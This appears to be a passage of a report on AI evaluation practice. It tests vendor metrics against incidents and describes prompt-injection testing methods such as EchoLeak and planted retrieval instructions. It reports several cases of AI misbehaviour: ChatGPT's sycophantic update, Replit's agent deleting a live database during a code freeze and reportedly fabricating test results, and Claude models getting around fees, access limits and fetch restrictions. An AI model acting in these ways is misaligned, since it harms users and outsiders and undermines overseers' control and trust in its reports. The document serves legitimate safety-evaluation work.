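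On the other hand, some silence surely reflects a lack of testing, since 23% of LangChain's respondents with agents in production said they did no evaluation. Those respondents worked at many kinds of company, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the well-known products in the Index.

The distinction matters less to a customer. A shop choosing a platform can't use results it hasn't seen, so it would have to ask for them or run its own tests. Even if the results were published, it would have to test its own setup.

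The audit describes products as they were on December 31, 2025, and some developers may have published more since. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* was later published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and its website still accepts corrections. The researchers promised to keep developers' replies confidential, so outsiders can't see which entries the companies disputed.

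Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes some of the company's more recent work, including work on evaluation with government AI institutes in the United States and elsewhere, and contributions to benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry group. This work may well improve Microsoft's testing, but general information about a company doesn't count toward an agent's entry in the Index. To fill in the missing Index entries for Copilot Studio, Microsoft would have to publish evidence about agents built with it.

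## Incident reports: would the recommended tests have caught the harm?

A company's published tests show only what it was willing to disclose. An incident report describes a product that has already failed, so it allows a more direct check of whether the metrics vendors recommend for that type of product would have caught the harm if the developer had run them.

Most answers are inferences, because incident reports seldom include the tests a developer ran. OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update is an exception. For the other products, the likely scores come from applying vendors' metric definitions, as of late 2026, by hand to the reported events. Some of these metrics didn't exist when the older incidents happened. The reports also omit the category each developer used to choose tests, so it has to be inferred from what the product did.

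### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In one exchange, which Bloomberg reported and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

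OpenAI's process before a release had four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Conversations in which staff judged the model by feel | Some testers said the behavior felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Not stated, but they didn't stop the release |
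| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns from a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of its release process. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the research had already produced a usable test, which would make this an unselected metric rather than a missing one.

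The A/B test also worked like a blind metric. Participants were talking to the sycophantic model, so some of the harm probably occurred during the test. But the ratings recorded whether people liked the replies, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable ones. The update's training had used the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, so a good result was weak evidence that the training had gone well.

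Averaging would have hidden some of the harm even if the people affected had complained. If 0.5% of conversations went badly and each of those users switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, approval would fall by half a percentage point. A one-point rise among everyone else would more than offset that.

The metrics that vendors recommend for chatbots would probably have done no better. In the exchange about hunger, the user asked for affirmations and got them, so conversation completeness and goal accuracy should both be high. Helpfulness, which AWS recommends for customer-service agents, might be high too. Metrics from the other categories wouldn't help much. Task completion rewards the same thing as goal accuracy, and faithfulness can't be scored when the system hasn't fetched any documents.

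Microsoft's content-safety set covers self-harm, so it might have flagged the reply about hunger. It would be less likely to flag a cheerful reply urging someone to quit their job that afternoon, because the wording isn't violent, hateful or sexual.

In the exchange about hunger, too, the harmful reply answered a single request, so a short test could have revealed at least some of the problem if someone had thought to write one.

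This case is only indirect evidence about sorting tests by product type. OpenAI trained the model itself, and it describes its checks by purpose rather than by product category. It also had many more tests than the short lists that vendors suggest. The tests more likely missed the harm because the safety tests that could block a release were mostly about people who set out to misuse the model, whereas here the model could harm people using it normally.

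Inadequate measurement was only part of the failure. Some expert testers had noticed that something was wrong, even though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Good scores on metrics that didn't cover the harm therefore contributed to the failure by giving the company a reason to discount people who had partly seen it. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and allow behavior problems to block a release even when the A/B results look good.

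### What eight US states allege about ChatGPT

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged people to trust it and spend more time with it. They say ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and they want penalties, damages and court orders to change how it works.

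These are only allegations. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards. OpenAI had also introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger protections, in August.

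The alleged agreeableness resembles the fault in the withdrawn update, but the news reports don't link the alleged injuries to that update, which was in general use for only a few days. If the states are right, the problem lasted much longer.

The lawsuits combine several harms that would need different tests. None of the four frameworks discussed earlier has a ready-made metric for delusions that grow over many messages. For medical advice, DeepEval has a metric for inappropriate advice, but its suggested starting metrics for chatbots don't include it. A faithfulness metric would help there only if the record contained a reliable medical source to compare with the reply.

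Encouragement of self-harm is the hardest to classify, because OpenAI said in 2025 that it already tested answers about suicide. If the allegation is true, the tests may not have triggered the harm. The chatbot may answer a direct test question about suicide carefully but respond differently to a person who has confided in it for weeks. OpenAI may also have found the problem in testing and released the product anyway. The states claim that the company failed to disclose known risks adequately. If they prove that OpenAI knew about this risk, the case would be a bad decision about a known harm rather than a gap in measurement.

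### Hidden instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's emails, chats and documents. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim reported a flaw in it that they called EchoLeak. Hidden instructions in material from outside the company could make Copilot expose internal data to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes it as a "zero-click" attack, meaning the victim would not have to do anything. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record of the flaw published by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

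Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak and that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. An undetected attack remains possible, but EchoLeak is best treated as a serious weakness that researchers found before any known harm to customers.

Copilot fits best in the retrieval category because it answers from documents it fetches, although it also holds conversations. It would probably have passed every retrieval metric on an ordinary test suite, because the test documents wouldn't contain planted instructions. The main gap is therefore that the tests wouldn't trigger the harm.

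Adding a planted instruction to the test documents wouldn't be enough to catch the harm if the team kept the same metrics. Private facts copied accurately from a company's files are faithful to those files, just as Ms. Lind's real address was faithful to the note about her shoes. Content-safety scores wouldn't reveal the leak either, because the answer would contain no offensive language. The context relevance score might fall because the planted text had little to do with the question, but a developer would probably blame the search.

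A privacy metric could miss the leak too. The person using Copilot is usually allowed to see the company's documents, so a judge that compares the reply with that person's permissions may find nothing wrong. The harm comes from the data reaching someone else, so a tester would have to check what left the company's systems as well as what the user saw.

Microsoft's evaluator for indirect attacks is a better match for EchoLeak. With suitable test cases, it might have caught at least part of the attack, though not necessarily this particular route. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* says the attack combined prompt injection with conventional security flaws. A team that tested only how the model responds to planted text would not have examined those flaws.

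*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) calls the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. Such attacks depend on a system that has access to private data, reads text an attacker can influence, and can send data out. Those three properties come from how the system is connected, and a retrieval system, a chatbot or an agent can have all of them. A developer could therefore ask about them without first deciding what type of product it was.

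EchoLeak also supports the vendors' argument that red teams should handle safety. Outside specialists looking for weaknesses found a flaw that standard quality metrics were unlikely to reveal. However, they found it in a product already on sale, and the fix came about four months after their report.

### A wrong answer about an airline refund

Standard metrics should catch some well-known failures. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. It also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, where the written policy excluded requests made after travel.

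Moffatt bought tickets and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the reduced fare. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

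This answer contradicted the airline's own page, so faithfulness is the natural metric to try. To apply it by hand, assume that the system had fetched that page and that a judge divided the reply into five claims:

1. Air Canada offers reduced fares for a death in the immediate family.
2. Customers who need to travel immediately can ask for the reduced fare.
3. Customers who have already traveled can ask for it too.
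4. The deadline is 90 days after the date of issue.
5. Customers apply through the ticket refund form.

The quoted part of the page clearly contradicts the third claim. If the rest of the page doesn't contradict any others, DeepEval's faithfulness score is 4/5, or 0.8, which passes at the default threshold of 0.5 and would also pass at 0.7. The metric would then have detected the error that cost Moffatt the money without blocking the release. Strict mode would have blocked it, and Ragas' stricter definition could give a lower score.

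Even a strict metric could have caught the harm only if somebody had asked about applying after a trip and the system had fetched the right page. If it had fetched only the refund form, the answer might not have contradicted anything in the record.

This case counts against the idea that the recommended metrics ignore serious harm, because false information cost a customer money and every framework has a metric for false information. But the category still matters. Air Canada's customers used a "chatbot", and the recommended sets for chatbots leave out faithfulness. A team that classified the product as a chatbot could have left faithfulness as an unselected metric, testing tone and memory without checking any answers against the fare policy.

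The tribunal noted that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since the conversation took place on November 11, 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A person could have written the reply in advance, in which case the remedy would have been to proofread it. The ruling also doesn't describe any testing, and Ragas' metrics didn't appear until 2023. The case can therefore show that today's metrics cover this kind of error, but it can't show that Air Canada neglected a test it could have run.

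### A deleted production database

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from a user's instructions. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was not supposed to change the live system. SFist (2025) adds that he had instructed it to show all proposed changes before making them.

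Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called the deletion unacceptable. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database wouldn't work. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but an interview quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery.

Much of the coverage repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. A model generates such explanations the same way it generates other text, so this one isn't good evidence of what caused the deletion.

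The usual agent metrics give mixed results here. Microsoft's task adherence metric covers rules as well as goals, so it should have failed the run if the record included the freeze. The evaluator for prohibited actions might also have failed it. DeepEval's tool correctness metric could easily have passed it, because by default it compares only the names of tools. Coding agents often do much of their work through one general tool that runs commands. If Replit's agent did, the metric would treat a command that reads a table and a command that deletes it as the same call.

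Under AWS's recommendations, whether the tests could have caught the harm depends on the agent's category. The recommended tests for customer-service agents include instruction following, which could have caught the agent breaking the freeze. For agents that mainly use tools, AWS recommends only tool selection accuracy and tool parameter accuracy. Those tests might register the deletion as an error, but neither is designed to check whether the agent obeyed the user.

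The right metric would catch the deletion only if a test provoked it. According to the quoted interview, Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days. A comparable test would need a database full of records, a long history of work, an instruction to change nothing, and some fault that might lead the agent to intervene. A suite of short coding tasks on an empty database has none of these, so the most likely gap is that no test triggered the harm. Replit hasn't said what it tested, so this too is an inference.

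With such a test, the damage would be easy to detect, because comparing the database before and after the run would reveal the missing records.

The agent's messages would have been much less reliable evidence. *SaaStr*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, says the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data. A metric that counted the agent's summary of its own tests as proof that the software worked would miss the fabrication.

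One of Replit's fixes was to separate development databases from production ones automatically. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, whether or not anyone has written a test for deletion during a code freeze.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

A harmful action can also affect someone who has never used the product. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, the company described four kinds of behavior by its Claude models:

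- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

All of this happened in Anthropic's evaluations and internal use, not in a customer's product, and Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. So they are evidence of what an agent can do with live internet access, but not of harm to Claude's customers.

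Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned about it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the submission.

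This run would probably have scored well on the usual metrics for agents. The agent was told to invent a task and perform it, and it did both, so task completion should be high. Tool correctness requires a list of expected tool calls, which nobody could have written in advance for a page chosen at random. If someone had listed "fill in the form" afterwards, the tool correctness score would have been perfect.

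Task completion is a worse metric for some of the other cases, because it could reward the misbehavior. Anthropic calls most of the behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one case Claude queried a state agency's database without paying its fee. An agent that found the data this way would have completed its task, while one that stopped at the payment page and reported the problem would not. A team that chose between two versions of an agent by task completion alone could prefer the one that ignored the fee.

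The main gap is that none of the four frameworks has a ready-made metric for harm to people who aren't users. A custom rule could fill part of this gap, for example by failing any run in which the agent submits a form to a police force or an emergency service. The rule would have to check the agent's tool calls as well as its final message.

Checking the final state is harder here than in Replit's case because Anthropic couldn't inspect the police department's records. When an agent acts on someone else's system, a tester may have to rely on the trajectory, even though trajectory judges missed many harms in the browser runs Setia and colleagues studied.

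In this case, the trajectory did contain evidence of the false tip from the day it happened, but to find it, somebody had to ask whether Claude had affected outsiders. Rijo reports that most of the cases came from a review of transcripts that began in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests and looked for the most serious incidents first, turning to less serious ones only later.

The cases also show that realistic tests can cause the harm they are supposed to measure when they run on real websites. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior.

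### What incident reports can't show

An incident is a harm that got past whatever checks existed, so a collection of incidents will make any testing method look bad. If a suite caught 95 out of 100 harmful faults before release, the public would see only the five it missed. Incident reports can help identify a gap, but they can't show what share of harms a suite catches.

They also can't show how often a harm occurs. Let $N$ be the number of conversations a product handles, $h$ the share that cause harm, and $\rho$ the chance that a harmful conversation leads to a public report. The expected number of reports is

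$$E[R] = N\,h\,\rho.$$

Suppose the shop's assistant handles a million conversations in a year and five harmful ones are publicly reported. If one harmful conversation in ten is reported, there were probably about 50 of them. If one in a thousand is, there were probably about 5,000. We can't tell from the reports alone which is closer, because nobody knows $\rho$, the fraction of harmful conversations that are reported.

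Companies can withhold useful numbers. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, and the share of runs in which the behavior appeared.

Even a company with complete records can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which happened in January 2026 and which Anthropic found only in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. Most product teams have neither such records nor the means to search them, and customers can see only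 their own conversations.

Some harms are also much more likely to be reported than others. Moffatt had a screenshot and a page that contradicted it. Lemkin could see that his database was empty, and he had an audience to tell. But a courier who loses work after an invented complaint may never learn that an AI system wrote it. Similarly, the shop's assistant might refuse a customer a late refund because the request was in dialect, and give a polite and plausible answer. The customer has nothing to report, because they don't know that the same request in standard English would have succeeded. None of the incidents described here is a case of discrimination, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how common discrimination is.

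The attention an incident gets is also a poor guide to its severity. EchoLeak received a near-maximum severity score and has no known victim. The lawsuits against OpenAI allege injuries that would be far worse than a lost database, but courts would have to establish the facts and the cause. A person who harms themselves after talking to a chatbot may have done so for several reasons, and a transcript alone isn't enough to separate them.

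Many accounts come mainly from one side. Much of what is public about the Replit deletion comes from Lemkin's posts, and the AI Incident Database entry repeatedly uses the word "reportedly". OpenAI and Anthropic investigated themselves. Their reports are unusually detailed and include unflattering admissions, but each company chose what to describe.

It is easy to write a rule against sending false tips to a police website after an agent has done it, but before the event that rule would have been one of thousands of equally plausible ones. A fairer standard is whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. EchoLeak and the sycophantic update both meet that standard, since attacks similar to EchoLeak had already affected other products and OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time.

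### The cases compared

Product category could plausibly have decided the result in two of the six cases. Air Canada's error would probably have been checked with a faithfulness metric in a retrieval suite but not in a chatbot suite, and AWS's recommendations for different kinds of agent would have treated the Replit agent's violation of a code freeze differently. In the other four cases, running another category's recommended set would probably have changed little, because either no recommended set contained the necessary metric or the tests never created the conditions for harm.

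All the results in the table are inferences, apart from OpenAI's account of its own tests.

| Case | Closest category | Likely result on the usual metrics | What might have caught it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic ChatGPT update, 2025 | Chatbot | Mostly passes | A sycophancy test that could block the release | Missing or unselected metric, plus a blind A/B test |
| State lawsuits over ChatGPT, 2026 (alleged) | Chatbot | Passes for delusions, uncertain for self-harm | Long test conversations with criteria for delusions and self-harm | Missing metric for delusions, possibly untriggered harm for self-harm |
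| EchoLeak, 2025 (no known victims) | Retrieval system | Passes | Planted instructions, an indirect attack metric and a security review | Untriggered harm |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 | Chatbot or retrieval system | Passes as a chatbot, loses points as a retrieval system | Faithfulness in strict mode | Unselected metric, if treated as a chatbot |
| Replit deletion, 2025 | Agent | Fails task adherence, may pass tool correctness | A long test during a freeze, with a comparison of the database before and after | Untriggered harm |
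| False police tip by Claude, 2026 (internal test) | Agent | Passes | A rule about forms on real websites, applied to the tool calls | Missing metric |

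## The case for product categories, and methods that start from harms

The incidents are a reason to look for other ways of choosing tests, but sorting by product type has advantages that a replacement would have to keep.

Some metrics need data that only some systems produce. A team can't compute faithfulness for a chatbot that fetches no documents, or tool correctness for a system without tools. Product type also rules out some harms, since a system that can't write to a database can't delete an order. Grouping tests by product type lets developers reuse earlier teams' experience. A team's first retrieval system will probably fetch wrong passages and invent claims, as earlier systems did, and the standard metrics for these problems come with definitions and sample code.

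Short lists may also get used more, since testing is often a side task. A developer with a free afternoon can run four ready-made metrics, but might keep putting off a long review of everything that could go wrong. None of the surveys described earlier tested whether teams with shorter lists test more.

Longer lists of metrics also cost more to run. With 400 test cases, five metrics that use an LLM judge need 2,000 judgments after every change to the product, and twenty need 8,000. Irrelevant metrics add to that cost, and failing one can block a release for no good reason.

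### How false alarms add up

Suppose each of $m$ metrics has a probability $\alpha$ of wrongly failing a sound system. If their errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$P = 1-(1-\alpha)^m.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, a test with five metrics produces at least one false alarm 23% of the time, and a test with twenty does so 64% of the time. A team that tests 20 sound changes a month would have about five of them blocked if it used five metrics and about 13 if it used twenty. People who investigate 13 false alarms a month will probably start ignoring the results.

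Assuming that the metrics fail independently is a strong assumption, because many use the same judge model and may fail together when it makes an error. In the table's second row, a shared cause makes every metric fail at once 2.5% of the time, which accounts for half of each metric's false alarms.

| Assumption | Five metrics | Twenty metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 5% each | 23% | 64% |
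| Half of each metric's false alarms have a shared cause | 14% | 42% |
| All false alarms coincide | 5% | 5% |
| Independent errors, with each metric's rate cut to 5% ÷ $m$ | 4.9% | 4.9% |

When metrics' errors are correlated, a long list of them is less troublesome but probably also less useful. Metrics that raise false alarms together may also miss the same harms, so a twentieth metric adds little protection.

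The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the errors are correlated. This requires more lenient thresholds, so the team misses more harm. Suppose a metric's scores are normally distributed and a harmful fault lowers their average by 2.5 standard deviations. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the metric detects the fault 80% of the time. With twenty metrics, the correction reduces each metric's false-alarm rate to 0.25%, and the metric detects the fault only 38% of the time.

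Rerunning failed tests works better in this example. If the team blocks a release only when a metric fails twice in a row, each metric's false-alarm rate again falls to 0.25%, but the metric still catches the fault about 65% of the time. These figures hold only if errors are independent between runs and the fault is present in both. A harm that occurs in one run out of 50 usually wouldn't recur on the second run, so a team that finds a deleted order record should investigate it instead of rerunning the test.

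The calculation supports keeping the number of noisy metrics small, which is a sensible reason for DeepEval's limit of five. It doesn't support any particular five, so a team could choose metrics that cover five different harms. It also matters little for checks written in plain code, which rarely fail at random. Adding 15 reliable code checks to five noisy judges would leave the false-alarm rate at about 23%.

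The data requirements don't fully justify the categories either. A team needs fetched passages to compute faithfulness, but a product that customers call a chatbot may well fetch passages too, as Air Canada's might have done.

### Writing tests for errors found in real use

A team can also keep its list short by testing for the failures its own product has shown. Langfuse's *Choosing what to evaluate* advises developers to take most of their metrics from traces, which are records of real use. Developers read 30 to 50 traces, write a note on what went wrong in each, and mark it pass or fail. They then group the notes into types of failure and create a yes-or-no score for each type. Langfuse tells developers to write tests for errors they discover and not to "focus on imaginary ones".

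It makes an exception for fixed requirements. Safety rules, legal obligations and required formats get a test from the first day, even if nobody has seen the product break them. Langfuse calls these tests guardrails. It advises teams to drop most metrics that have stayed at 100% for months, but to keep the guardrails.

Langfuse also says every metric should be tied to a decision, such as blocking a release or opening an investigation. It cites an OpenAI example in which a system for processing receipts got merchants' names wrong 85% of the time. The system's purpose was to decide which receipts to audit, and the errors didn't affect that, so the team stopped tracking them.

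This approach avoids the problem of category labels, because the team looks at what its product does. It should work well for common failures that are visible in a trace, such as misquoting the returns policy, but it works poorly for rare ones. If one conversation in 1,000 causes serious harm, a team that reads 50 traces has about a 5% chance of seeing a case, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. At that rate, a support assistant that handles a million conversations a year would cause serious harm about 1,000 times.

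Harm to people who aren't users is hard to notice even in a trace that contains it. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to complain about a courier, and the assistant adds an accusation that the customer never made. The trace shows a request, a well-written email to the courier's employer and a grateful customer. A developer would probably mark it as a pass unless they checked the accusation, and nothing prompts them to check, because the customer got the complaint they wanted and the courier isn't in the conversation to object.

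Guardrails could cover both problems, since a team can test for an invented accusation before one occurs. But Langfuse's procedure for reading traces won't produce requirements for harms that haven't appeared in them. Methods that begin with a list of risks are meant to supply those requirements.

### Checking whether the chosen tests cover the risks

*EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026) describes open-source software from NHS England, which runs England's health service. Users enter their task, its risks and any other requirements into an interactive guide, which suggests test methods. After they choose some, the guide reports which risks those methods don't fully cover. If the shop entered privacy leaks as a risk and then chose only faithfulness and answer relevancy, a correct report would list privacy as uncovered. This addresses missing and unselected metrics, provided the user enters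 the risk and the guide has accurate information about what each method covers.

EvalSense also has tools for checking whether a metric responds to the faults it is supposed to detect. Dejl and Pearson tried them on clinical notes that six open models wrote from 120 doctor-patient conversations. They had a model rewrite the notes in three ways: rephrasing them without changing the meaning, making minor changes to the content, and making major changes. A good metric should give lower scores the more the content changes.

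The 13 versions of metrics they compared varied widely in how well their scores matched the expected ranking. The average correlation was 0.999 for the best LLM judge and 0.049 for ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words shared with a reference text. Because a metric only has to rank three fairly distinct levels, the 0.999 doesn't show that the judge would notice one wrong dose in a long note.

A product team could adapt this method to find metrics that miss a harm. The shop might take 50 sound replies, add another customer's address to each, put the same address in the fetched passages, and score both versions. As with Ms. Lind's address, the faithfulness score wouldn't fall, which would show the team that the metric can't detect this leak. The case study itself concerned the accuracy and completeness of clinical notes. Dejl and Pearson didn't test whether people who use the guide choose better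 tests or find more harm.

### Putting threats inside a working system

A test can also fail to trigger a harm because the attack never reaches the part of the system it is meant to test. If a tester hides an instruction in a document and the final answer is harmless, the model may have ignored the instruction, or the search may never have fetched the document.

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, separate these possibilities by inserting the attack directly into the text passing between two components, then scoring its effect at several later steps. The researchers, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, tried this on NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web, summarizes what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report.

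They chose threats by considering the assistant's purpose, what it could do, where an attack could enter and the worst possible result. This gave 22 scenarios: eight in which the user made an improper request and 14 in which the attack came from retrieved text. They ran each of 21 attacks five times per scenario, for 2,310 runs, and scored each run at three steps, for 6,930 measurements. A score of 0 meant the attack had no effect and 1 meant it fully succeeded.

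The average score for improper requests from users barely changed, from 0.42 at the first summary to 0.44 in the final report, but the average for attacks in retrieved text fell from 0.38 to 0.17. A test of the final report alone would have missed that the first summary was much more vulnerable to these attacks. A developer who later removed the refining steps to save money might accidentally remove much of the protection.

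The researchers skipped the search and delivered each attack straight to the model, so the 0.17 isn't the probability that a planted document would succeed in ordinary use. Also, 19 of the 22 scenarios succeeded at least once, which can't be seen from averages. For four scenarios involving unwanted links or text, new instructions to the model cut the scores by about half, but every scenario still succeeded at least once. In a separate experiment with 2,200 harmful requests, instructions combined with a small filter model reduced successful attacks from 24.0% to 3.7%.

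Two of the scenarios tested whether the assistant would collect personal details of people who weren't using it, such as the email addresses of scientists whose papers it had read. That goes beyond the four testing frameworks. But the two bias scenarios tested only for stereotyped claims in a report, so they wouldn't detect unequal decisions.

Ghosh and colleagues state several limits:

- The LLM judge gave the same score as a human on 76.8% of a sample of 99 final reports. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, the two were within half a point of each other 98% of the time.
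- The scenarios left out manipulation over several turns and misuse of tools, since the assistant's search tools can only read.
- The study covered attacks and misuse but not accidents, such as those caused by an unclear request.
- The main study didn't measure how useful the assistant remained after the added protections.
- The scores apply to this assistant as configured.

The omitted accidents and tool misuse are among the main risks for an assistant that issues refunds. The shop could still use the method by planting a refund instruction after the document search and checking whether any money moved.

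### How NIST and OWASP classify risks

Teams that want a starting list of risks can use published classifications, such as those from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Most of these classifications also divide risks by type of system to some degree.

| Guidance | Main way of sorting | Division by type of system |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft classification of attacks, November 2026 | Stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge | Partial, by machine-learning method, with a separate index for agents |
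| NIST's security control overlays, in development | Type of use | Yes |
| NIST's incident workshop report, November 2026 | Attack, misuse, malfunction or unintended action | No |
| OWASP's lists for 2026 | Type of security risk | Partial, with separate lists for language-model applications and agents |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) is the draft classification of attacks, open for comment until December 18, 2026. The 2025 edition covered predictive and generative AI (HSToday, *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*). The new draft focuses on agents, according to NIST's announcement (2026).

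NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* comes closest to the product categories that testing frameworks use. (US federal agencies now have to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence.") It lists five uses: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. It has no separate overlay for retrieval systems.

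But the overlays don't start from separate lists. As NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains, each one adjusts a single catalog of security controls, which applies to any kind of software. A testing framework could use the same structure. In the notation from earlier, the recommended set for category $c$ would be

$$M(c) = B \cup A(c),$$

where $B$ is a base set for every product and $A(c)$ contains the additions for that type. Microsoft's advice to run content-safety metrics on every application already does this for harmful text. The category would then add tests without removing any from the base.

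OWASP has separate lists of risks for language-model applications and for agents, but the division between them is not strict. OWASP (2026) published the current application list in August and mapped it to the agent list. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the application list's first three entries are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and excessive agency (systems that can do too much). Another entry covers weaknesses in the stores that retrieval systems search. A chatbot developer who reads the whole list will therefore come across risks of retrieval and of tools. The agent list adds more specialized entries, which include hijacked goals, poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by FINOS, an open-source foundation for financial services.

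These lists mainly cover security, which limits what a team can take from them. NIST's overlays protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. An assistant could refuse refunds to dialect speakers more often without exposing data, corrupting a record or going offline. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also covers malfunctions and unintended actions, as well as attacks. That would include an agent that deletes a database by mistake, but the report is about managing incidents, not choosing tests.

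### A test list based on what the assistant can do

A team can derive its own list of harms from the system's design. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency, analyzes agents by the actions they can carry out on their own, such as running code or modifying documents. Different tools can allow the same action, so this list is shorter than one made tool by tool. The framework also applies stricter controls to systems with more capabilities and lighter ones to low-risk systems.

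For the shop's support assistant, the team can extend this idea to four questions:

- **What can it read?** Customers' messages, order records, the returns policy, staff notes and suppliers' product sheets.
- **What can it say, and to whom?** It replies to customers and emails complaints to courier companies.
- **What can it change?** Refunds, orders and customer accounts.
- **Whom can it affect?** The customer, other customers, couriers and the shop.

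The team then asks how each item could cause harm, which produces eight tests. Text that the assistant reads might be private or contain planted instructions. A message might be false or abusive, and a change might be unrequested. People might be treated unequally or have no way to find out what happened to them.

| What the assistant can do | Test | Grading | Recommended sets that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
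| Answer from the returns policy | Ask about deadlines and exceptions | A judge compares the reply with the policy | Retrieval |
| Read notes about other customers | Put invented names and addresses in the notes | Code searches replies and emails for them | None |
| Read suppliers' product sheets | Plant an instruction to refund a certain account | Code checks the refund records | None |
| Reply to angry customers | Send insults and provocations | A judge looks for abusive replies | All three at Microsoft, none elsewhere |
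| Hold long conversations | Simulate a customer with a growing obsession | A judge reads the whole conversation | None |
| Change orders and accounts | Make ordinary refund requests | Code compares the database before and after | Agent, in part |
| Decide on late refunds | Send 200 matched pairs of requests | A statistical test compares the refund rates | None |
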